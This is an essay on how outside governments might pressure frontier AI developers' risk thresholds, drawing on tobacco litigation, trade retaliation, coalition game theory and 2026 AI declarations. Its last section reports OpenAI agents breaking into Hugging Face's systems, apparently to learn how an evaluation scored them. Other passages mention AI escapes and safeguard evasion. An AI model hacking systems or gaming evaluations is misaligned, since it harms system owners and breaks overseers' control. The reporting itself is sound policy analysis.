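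The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay the full cost of the arbitration and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses. The $7 million was 70% of those expenses, according to the case report *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A*, so the defence cost about $10 million.

### Australia's plain packaging

Australia's Tobacco Plain Packaging Act of 2011 went further than Uruguay's rules. It removed logos and brand designs from packets and left only the product's name in a standard typeface. Opponents challenged it in Australia's highest court, in an investment arbitration and at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

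| Challenge | What the challengers wanted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies in the High Court | the law struck down | 2011–2012 | dismissed |
| Philip Morris Asia in arbitration | repeal, or billions of dollars | 2011–2017, including costs | tribunal refused to hear the claim |
| Exporting countries at the WTO | changes to the law | 2012–2020 | dismissed, then dismissed on appeal |

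In the High Court, the companies argued that Australia had acquired their property without fair compensation, which the country's constitution forbids. Six of the seven judges disagreed, because the government had restricted the companies' trademarks without gaining any property itself.

Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, sued Australia under a 1993 investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. It served its notice of arbitration on the day parliament passed the Act, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*. In December 2015 the tribunal unanimously refused to decide the claim. It found an abuse of rights because Philip Morris had moved its Australian subsidiaries under the Hong Kong company mainly to gain the treaty's protection, when a dispute was already reasonably likely (Williams, 2016, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*). Australia therefore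 won without a ruling on whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

The arbitration was expensive even for a rich country. IAReporter's *Final costs details are released in Philip Morris v. Australia* puts the cost of Australia's defence at just under A$39 million, though this may include other plain-packaging cases. The tribunal made Philip Morris pay only part of Australia's costs because one of Australia's arguments on jurisdiction had failed, according to Linklaters' *The conclusion of the Phillip Morris v Australia saga*.

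Only governments can bring WTO complaints. Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia each brought one against Australia over plain packaging, and tobacco companies reportedly helped some of them with legal costs. The five governments argued that Australia had interfered unjustifiably with trademarks and restricted trade more than it needed to. Ukraine dropped out. Unlike the investment tribunal, the WTO panel ruled on whether the policy was justified, and in 2018 it rejected the other four complaints. It found that plain packaging helped to reduce smoking, and that the complainants had not shown that alternatives such as higher taxes would reduce it as much while restricting trade less. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost in June 2020.

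### How the two countries won

Both countries belonged to the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty adopted in 2003. The convention helped Uruguay answer the charge that its rules lacked scientific support. The tribunal accepted that the rules drew on work done under the convention, which was based on scientific evidence, so Uruguay did not have to commission its own research on packet design.

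The WHO and the convention's secretariat also sent the tribunal a written submission in January 2015, as did the Pan American Health Organization, according to the case note *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*. These organizations had expertise that a small health ministry could hardly have matched, and Philip Morris would have found it hard to dismiss them as biased towards Uruguay.

Uruguay also had help paying its lawyers. Its government had reportedly considered softening the rules in 2010, before Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to support the defence. In 2015 the Bloomberg and Gates foundations set up a $4 million fund to help other poor and middle-income countries facing tobacco cases.

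Both governments could enforce their rules at home while the cases continued. An inspector could check in a Montevideo shop whether the warning covered 80% of a packet. Philip Morris had to comply or stop selling in Uruguay, but it didn't have to change its packets in any other country. La Opinión's *Foley Hoag Helps Uruguay Secure Landmark Victory Over Philip Morris*, a statement by Uruguay's lawyers, says adult smoking fell from 35% to 22% between 2005 and 2014. The lawyers credit "these and other measures", so it is unclear how much the packaging rules contributed.

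The US government mostly stayed out of these disputes. Since the late 1990s, Congress has used spending laws to bar several departments from using their money to fight foreign tobacco-marketing restrictions that treat all companies alike. Uruguay and Australia therefore did not have to overcome the multinational's home government to defeat the company.

### Laws delayed by the threat of litigation

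Companies can also benefit from cases they lose if other governments postpone similar laws while waiting for a ruling. Campaigners call this regulatory chill and often cite the Uruguay case as an example.

New Zealand provides the clearest evidence. In 2013 its government announced that it would introduce plain packaging but would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's law to be resolved. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, after Philip Morris had lost both arbitrations. The litigation almost certainly caused some of the delay.

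The evidence from other countries is weaker. Canada considered plain packaging in 1994 and dropped the idea after tobacco companies circulated a legal opinion by Carla Hills, a former US trade representative, warning of claims under the North American Free Trade Agreement. But Canada's tobacco laws were facing a challenge in its Supreme Court, which overturned important advertising restrictions in 1995. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Namibia had not yet implemented a 2010 law requiring large warnings, after the industry repeatedly warned that the law violated trade treaties. A shortage of officials or a lack of political interest could also have delayed the law.

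Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics found little sign of it in health, safety and environmental regulation. Carolina Moehlecke, in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020), found some evidence that the tobacco disputes slowed similar rules elsewhere, though she considered the threat to states' sovereignty limited. The effect was hard for both to measure because a law that nobody proposes leaves no record.

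Threats of litigation have probably delayed tobacco laws more often than they have stopped them. More than twenty countries, including Canada, have adopted plain packaging. A delay like New Zealand's, which lasted about three years, would matter more in AI because a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Canada's digital services tax

Canada gave way much faster in a dispute with Washington. Its 3% digital services tax applied to large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users above an exempt amount. The first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced plans to withdraw it.

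The tax was worth an estimated C$7.2 billion over five years, while about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States. Trump could therefore easily threaten a much larger loss. He resumed the talks, but on 1 August he raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% anyway, citing other complaints. A government that gives up a rule to avoid retaliation may still face tariffs over something else.

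India abolished its tax on online advertising in 2025, and New Zealand dropped a planned digital services tax. Britain kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. In June 2026 more than a dozen countries had such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Trump was then threatening a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed one, regardless of existing trade deals.

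### American pressure over EU digital rules

The European Union has resisted for longer. Many of its disputes with Washington concern the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to compete more fairly, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content. Neither law is about catastrophic AI risk, but the EU has fined companies including Google, a frontier developer.

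Twenty-five members of Congress asked Trump on 21 July 2026 to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (Qazinform, *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*).

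Trump then announced an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows tariffs on countries that treat American commerce unfairly. He predicted that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed". Google's spokesman thanked the administration for its "engagement" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Leicht expects developers to seek this kind of help if European safety rules become a burden.

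| US measure | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans on five Europeans | December 2025 | imposed |
| 100% tariff over digital services taxes | June 2026 | threatened |
| Section 301 investigation of EU technology fines | July 2026 | announced, apparently not yet opened |
| Support for X's case against an EU fine | September 2026 | application filed with the EU court |
| 15% tariff on EU goods over excess industrial capacity | November 2026 | proposed, with hearings from 25 January 2027 |

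The best evidence on the July investigation is an opinion article. Four months after Trump promised to begin it immediately, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to formally open it. He may have held it back as a bargaining threat, or his officials may have been busy with other tariffs.

The proposed 15% tariff comes from a separate investigation into manufacturing. But National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that the rate for the EU could rise to 20% if Washington is dissatisfied with the consultations or the EU's existing commitments. Those commitments include a promise in the 2025 trade agreement not to charge American technology companies network usage fees, so Washington could use the higher rate to press the EU on digital policy too.

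The visa bans covered Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. An AI safety evaluator could be especially vulnerable to such a ban, because much of the work requires visits to developers in California.

In September 2026, the US government also applied to support the social media platform X in its court challenge to a €120 million fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight* reports that the EU's General Court must first decide whether the US has enough of a legal interest to take part. This is a fairly mild form of pressure, since the judges can reject the US government's arguments.

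The EU has continued to enforce its rules despite these threats. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). In November, EU leaders discussed an EU-wide digital tax, and the State Department objected. The tax would also need the agreement of every member state, and TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that Ireland is firmly against it and several others are reluctant.

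A small country could not count on holding out as long as the EU has, but it might have more time than Canada had in 2025, when Trump could impose tariffs quickly under an emergency-powers law. The Supreme Court ruled against those tariffs in February 2026, and he now relies mainly on Section 301, which requires an investigation first. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists 12 March 2026 as the start of an investigation into forced labour, and the resulting tariffs took effect about four and a half months later. The investigation into industrial capacity began a day earlier and will take more than ten months to reach its hearings. Washington can still act much faster through visas and export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

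### What carries over to AI

Uruguay won a dispute over how Philip Morris packaged cigarettes sold in Uruguay. It never told the company how to make cigarettes or what to sell elsewhere, so the AI equivalent is a dispute over deployment terms. A risk threshold instead guides a decision that a developer makes in another country, often before it has a product to sell.

The nearest equivalent to a tobacco packaging rule would be a rule about the finished model. A country could forbid the sale of any model that gives useful answers to a standard set of dangerous biology questions, and its regulator could buy a subscription and test the model. The developer could comply by adding a filter for that country, as Philip Morris complied by making packets for the local market, and leave its risk threshold unchanged.

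Much of the Uruguay tribunal's reasoning could help a government defend such a rule, although other tribunals do not have to follow it. The government would need to show that it had acted in good faith, treated all companies alike and relied on evidence. It would have no AI treaty with the scientific backing of the tobacco convention and no years of statistics on deaths caused by frontier models, but it could cite the developer's own safety framework. If OpenAI had already rated a model Critical, the company would struggle to persuade a tribunal that a foreign restriction on the same model was arbitrary.

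Demanding the developer's trade secrets would be riskier. The tobacco companies lost partly because owning a trademark gives no absolute right to use it, but a trade secret loses its value once others know it. Greer has already accused the EU of "de facto forced technology transfer" under the Digital Markets Act. Requiring a developer to hand over model weights would invite the same accusation, while testing the public version would be easier to defend.

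Governments that host data centres should be careful about what they promise. Uruguay defeated the legitimate expectations claim against it because it had made no specific commitment on tobacco rules. If a host guarantees in an investment contract that its AI rules will not change for ten years, a developer could use the guarantee to challenge a later safety law.

The administration has also left some room for security rules. In October 2026 the US ambassador Andrew Puzder threatened "devastating" retaliation if the EU limited American companies such as SpaceX, but accepted that Europe may protect government and other sensitive data, according to Infostart's *Üzenet Washingtonból* (2026). A small country would therefore have a better chance with a narrow rule, such as security tests for models used in its power grid, than with a tax or a large fine. Washington might object even to a narrow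 rule, particularly if it delayed an American model and let a Chinese one through.

Outside funding would help much less against tariffs than it did against a lawsuit. If a small country exports $2 billion of goods a year to the United States, an extra 15% tariff would come to $300 million a year if sales stayed the same, about thirty times what Uruguay spent on its entire legal defence. American importers would bear some of that, but sales would probably fall. A foundation that can pay for a few years of lawyers could not compensate a country's exporters on that scale.

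## Whether outside states can act together

A group of governments could cover losses that a foundation could not afford. A 15% tariff might cost a small exporter $300 million a year, but if twenty governments shared that cost, each would pay $15 million. Together they could also withhold more from a developer, which would find twenty markets harder to replace than one. But a safer threshold protects every country, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others.

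### Why each state would rather let others pay

The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If nobody can exclude a member of a group from a benefit, each member does best by letting the others provide it. The group may then go without the benefit, even though every member wants it.

Suppose ten similar states are deciding whether to threaten a developer. Every state that joins makes a stricter threshold more likely, which is worth 10 points to each of the ten. A state that joins loses 40 points from reduced trade and American retaliation.

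| What the other nine do | This state joins | This state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All nine join | 60 | 90 |
| Four join | 10 | 40 |
| None joins | −30 | 0 |

Each state is 30 points better off outside whatever the others do, so all ten stay out and get nothing. If all ten had joined, each would have gained 60. The United States can make this worse by offering one state a separate deal. A tariff exemption worth 20 points would leave that state 50 points better off outside.

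Side payments can bring in a reluctant state. If nine states have joined and each pays the tenth 4 points to join, the tenth gets 96 instead of the 90 it would get by staying out. The other nine also gain, because each ends up with 56 instead of 50. But each of the nine would prefer that the other eight pay, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

Acting simultaneously helps states if it spreads the retaliation among them. Suppose each member of a group gains 10 points by belonging, and Washington can inflict 80 points of damage in total, which it divides equally among the members. A state that joined alone would lose all 80, while each of ten members would lose only 8. None of the ten would then want to leave, but no state would want to join first, so they would have to join together. Washington could still break up the group by concentrating the whole punishment on one member.

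A minimum membership rule also changes each state's choice. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten have joined, a state that refuses gets nothing and a state that signs gets 60 points. But Washington can then stop the whole agreement by offering one state something worth slightly more than 60. With a minimum of five, the agreement is easier to start but would probably stay at five members, because each member would get 10 points while each state outside would get 50 without contributing anything. ControlAI's proposed coalition, which would take effect at 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, gives states the same reason to stay out once it passes those figures.

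Real states are much less equal than these ten. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop the supply of new AI chips without help from other states. Olson thought small groups were more likely to succeed, because each member can see that its contribution matters. But these four would be the obvious targets for retaliation.

### The September call

The broadest joint effort so far began on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories cite recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. They ask for three things:

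- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

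The last request comes closest to giving outside states a role in risk thresholds, but its effect would depend on whose thresholds the institution used. If it used the developers' thresholds, governments would meet only after OpenAI or Anthropic had decided that a model was dangerous. If the institution set its own, governments could also meet about a model that the company considered safe. The leaders did not choose between these options, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that their statement defines no thresholds, creates no agency and requires no testing.

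Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's compulsory inspections mostly cover countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to open. The signatories are asking for more than this, because an AI agency would have to start with companies in the two most powerful countries.

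None of the signatories promised to withhold anything if a developer or superpower refused, which probably made them easier to recruit. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes. Committing a country to an embargo would almost certainly take longer than endorsing a statement.

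### Who signed

The official list of signatories has 22 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same count. Early reports gave different numbers, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) has 21 countries in its headline but 22 in its web address.

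The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France is not on the list, even though it was arranging a UN Security Council meeting on AI for the same week. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* also noted that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were absent. The statement stayed open for other leaders to sign.

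France, Britain and Japan did sign a second text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Some of the most important suppliers signed neither text.

| State | What it could withhold | September call, first list | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | signed | signed |
| Japan | photoresist, wafers, coating machines | absent | signed |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | absent | absent |
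| Taiwan | advanced chipmaking | absent | absent |
| United Arab Emirates | electricity for data centres | signed | absent |
| Kazakhstan | uranium | signed | absent |

The Netherlands is the only one of the four chip suppliers on both lists. Taiwan's absence is weak evidence of its views, since it is not a UN member and most of the signatories do not recognise it as a state. South Korea's absence is harder to explain, because it already has a law aimed at powerful models. Eleven of the 20 countries on the first list belong to NATO, so they would be pressing the United States, which guarantees their defence.

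The rough figures below compare the signatories' economic weight with the coalition proposal's activation rule. They use International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP at market exchange rates and UN population estimates, both for 2025.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries on the first list | 15% | 6% |
| Those countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% |
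| All of these, with Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone from the Paris list | 32% | 12% |
| Needed to activate the coalition treaty | 20% | 20% |

The 20 countries alone would meet neither condition. Counting the whole EU is generous, because von der Leyen's signature does not bind the member states, and the EU needs their unanimous agreement to impose sanctions. Even so, the largest group in the table is about 670 million people short. India could make up the difference by itself, or Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil could together.

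These countries would probably want something in return. The September signatories promised to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits and to give all regions access to scientific capacity, which is the start of a side payment, but they attached no money to it. Signing an appeal also commits a country to much less than joining a treaty with trade sanctions, so the percentages show how large such a coalition could be if every signatory went much further than it has.

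### The superpowers' response

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The next day, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China's position as the opposite of Washington's.

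Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already proposed a milder American plan in July, a US standards body to which developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. According to Reporter.gr, some companies and officials liked the idea, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk told Trump they opposed it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both asked for a global standards body at the UN, so outside states have some support among developers. They would still have to overcome resistance from Trump, who has listened to opponents of the US plan.

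The United States and China also agreed to deal with each other directly. Axios reported that on 25 September Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal on incidents. It could still make an eventual agreement between the two countries on limits more likely, which the coalition's supporters want. But it also gives cautious governments a good excuse to wait for the outcome of those talks.

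Some countries have their own reasons to act, which the simple payoff table leaves out. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If Australia demanded stronger controls in response, it would be protecting its own systems as well as everyone else's. Further incidents could therefore make countries less tempted to leave the work to others, though an affected country might settle for better security at home or an apology.

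Governments that want every state involved can use the UN's dialogue on AI. All 193 member states took part in its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Several developers will probably release new frontier models before then.

### Canada's proposed board

Carney has proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they behave as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Governments follow the Financial Stability Board's recommendations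 voluntarily, so a board that closely copied it could warn a developer that its model was dangerous but could not stop the release.

Canada pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August, which may make it more willing than most states to lead an effort Washington dislikes. Yet when reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic laws it was preparing and to the $150 million it was investing in the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. The investment is a real commitment, but it funds research rather than pressuring developers.

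By 3 December Solomon had called the board urgent and said Canada wanted to set it up "very quickly". According to Global News, he did not answer directly when reporters asked whether its creation was confirmed. After more than two months of diplomacy, Canada had announced no members, budget or starting date. That pace is normal for setting up an international body but slow compared with AI development.

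### The Paris Declaration

Fewer governments signed the November declaration than the September call, but some developers signed it too. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The first reports had fewer states because some signatures came late or went unreported. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, for example, reported six. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

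The companies committed to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including those still in training or used only internally. But the declaration does not specify how dangerous a model must become before its developer has to shut it down.

The governments and companies also agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Other commitments are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which OpenAI could reasonably read as permission to continue as before. They also accept safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. An American administration could argue that, for OpenAI and Anthropic, this means American authorities.

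Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French version of the same text, cites the September call as part of its groundwork. But the signatories dropped that call's phrase about capability thresholds and agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The governments may have accepted weaker language to get the companies and Japan to sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

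Japan and Britain also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains six days after the Paris meeting. This suggests that neither country was preparing to use its supplies or market against American developers. A government can still consistently support both texts, and it can want good relations with Washington while having real concerns about safety.

### The EU after the midterms

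In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that Trump would now be weaker. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, also plans to make AI a priority there.

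A friendlier Congress would be of limited help to the EU. It could pass a testing law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Only a president can bring the United States into a treaty, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The EU's best hope is probably that the voters who worried about AI in November also change the administration's calculations, which Brussels could encourage but not control.

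As reported, the push relies on persuasion. The EU has not said it would restrict access to its market if Washington refused a pact, nor has it offered money to countries that might suffer for supporting one. The three policy groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back both Canada's board and full enforcement of the AI Act.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, warns in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would put enforcement first, and thinks the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking. If the EU acted first, it would risk American retaliation but would not need Japan or Trump to agree. Other governments could see how severely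 the United States responded before deciding whether to join.

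## What has actually moved developers' thresholds

Developers have revised their frameworks often since 2023 and have usually given reasons, but there is no public evidence that an outside state has made a developer treat a lower level of ability as dangerous. Outside states did help persuade several companies to write risk thresholds in the first place, and EU law has added to the risks for which OpenAI sets thresholds.

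### What the Seoul summit achieved

In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit at which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government said the companies would state which risks they considered intolerable and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

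Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed with frameworks or drafts in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. These four might have written them anyway, but the Seoul deadline probably explains why so many appeared in the same month. This is the clearest effect outside states have had, though it affected whether companies had thresholds and not how strict those thresholds were.

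The companies kept control over where to set their thresholds, but agreed to take input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". South Korea's government is the home government for Samsung and Naver, which also signed, but OpenAI's is the US government.

At the same summit, 27 nations also promised to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government. They still had no common threshold to put to developers in September 2026, when the leaders of 20 countries called for common standards.

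### The main changes since Seoul

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason given | Outside state's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise to set thresholds and hold back models they cannot make safe enough | tighter | joint agreement | South Korea and Britain hosted the summit |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research but tests less often | mixed | lessons from the first year | none known |
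| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a clause on competitors | mostly looser | focus on severe harm | none known |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | looser | they add little to the risks in question | none known |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation and expands its rules on loss of control | tighter | its own research | possibly the EU |
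| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge and adds risk reports | mostly looser | competitors would carry on | none known |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for new weapons | possibly looser | closer fit to the threat | none known |
| May 2026 | OpenAI sets tiers for manipulation and loss of control in a separate document | tighter on paper | legal duties | EU law |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research | looser | hard to define | none known |
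| August–September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training, tightens monitoring and rates Astra Critical | tighter | a security breach and Astra's abilities | none known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halts training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | tighter | a second escape and unmet safety standards | none known |
| November 2026 | Anthropic reportedly activates part of its policy | tighter | unclear | none known |

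Anthropic made several of these changes when its models were close to a threshold. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its next security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to cover. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

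Anthropic revised that threshold again on 8 July. AI now meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it plausibly doubles the speed of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding test because improvements multiply. If better algorithms and more computing power would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, Anthropic would look for a year in which they made it 81 times as effective.

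Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools would have doubled the rate of progress but something else, such as a chip shortage, cancelled out the gain, because progress might continue at its old speed. That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it lets a company rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering stricter duties.

The published explanations for Anthropic's threshold changes could lead a sceptic to conclude that it moves its thresholds to make room for its next model. They are also consistent with the possibility that Anthropic may discover a definition is vague only when it has to apply it.

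### Competition as a cause

Competition best explains the most important loosening. Under its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped the promise in February 2026 because its competitors might not pause too. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It may still pause voluntarily.

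The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic also blamed the lack of federal agreement on AI regulation for the revision. On the day Anthropic published the new policy, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, but there is no evidence that this dispute caused the revision.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that the change broke promises others had relied on. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, could have made a similar complaint, because Anthropic's new position is hard to reconcile with its promise there not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But that promise was voluntary, so neither host could enforce it.

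OpenAI had prepared for the same problem in April 2025 with a clause that lets it loosen safeguards to match a rival, but only if the overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder. It also began publishing reports on how well its safeguards work, so the revision did not only loosen OpenAI's rules.

Competition can also make developers more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job.

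Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. An outside state that persuaded OpenAI to adopt such a safeguard might therefore influence Anthropic as well.

### Did the EU add risks to company frameworks?

The best evidence of European influence on developers comes from comparing the four risks in the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with the risks that company frameworks covered before and after it.

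| Risk named in the Code | OpenAI before | OpenAI after | Google DeepMind before | Google DeepMind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | main focus on biological and chemical | all four in a separate document | covered | covered |
| Cyberattacks | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Harmful manipulation | dropped in April 2025 | tiers in a separate document | not covered | added in September 2025 |
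| Loss of control | partly covered | tiers in a separate document | partly covered | expanded in September 2025 |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced its removal and said other policies would handle the problem. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Drafts of the Code had listed manipulation since November 2024, so the prospect of a European rule did not stop OpenAI from dropping it.

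In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as a document for "specific regulatory obligations". The framework has risk tiers for exactly the four risks in the Code and uses the EU's term "systemic risk". California also regulates frontier developers, but its law does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk. EU law is therefore very probably why OpenAI wrote tiers for manipulation a year after dropping it.

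This is a real change, but it may have little effect on OpenAI's decisions. The company put the new tiers in a compliance document and has not shown that they affected any model's release. Anthropic also keeps its main policy separate and addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in other documents. If this becomes normal practice, a government could make developers write a threshold without changing the ones they use to decide when to stop.

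The evidence about Google DeepMind is weaker. Apart from the timing, it is mainly that the company's description of loss of control closely resembles the Code's. But Google attributed the new manipulation threshold to its own research, and growing concern among researchers could explain why both Google's thresholds and the Code cover manipulation.

AI companies also influenced the rules. GovAI says that company frameworks were a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York, and AI companies commented on drafts of the Code. Similar wording could therefore have started with the companies. OpenAI signed the Code too but left manipulation out of its main framework, so signing cannot by itself explain Google's choice. Internal records, or a statement from Google that it had made the change because of the Code, would be much better evidence than the dates.

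### The Hugging Face breach

The largest recent changes at OpenAI followed an accident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made these models less likely to refuse cyber requests. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them.

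OpenAI immediately stopped its models from working in research clusters on any task where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Before the breach, it had monitored its riskiest training runs but not every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

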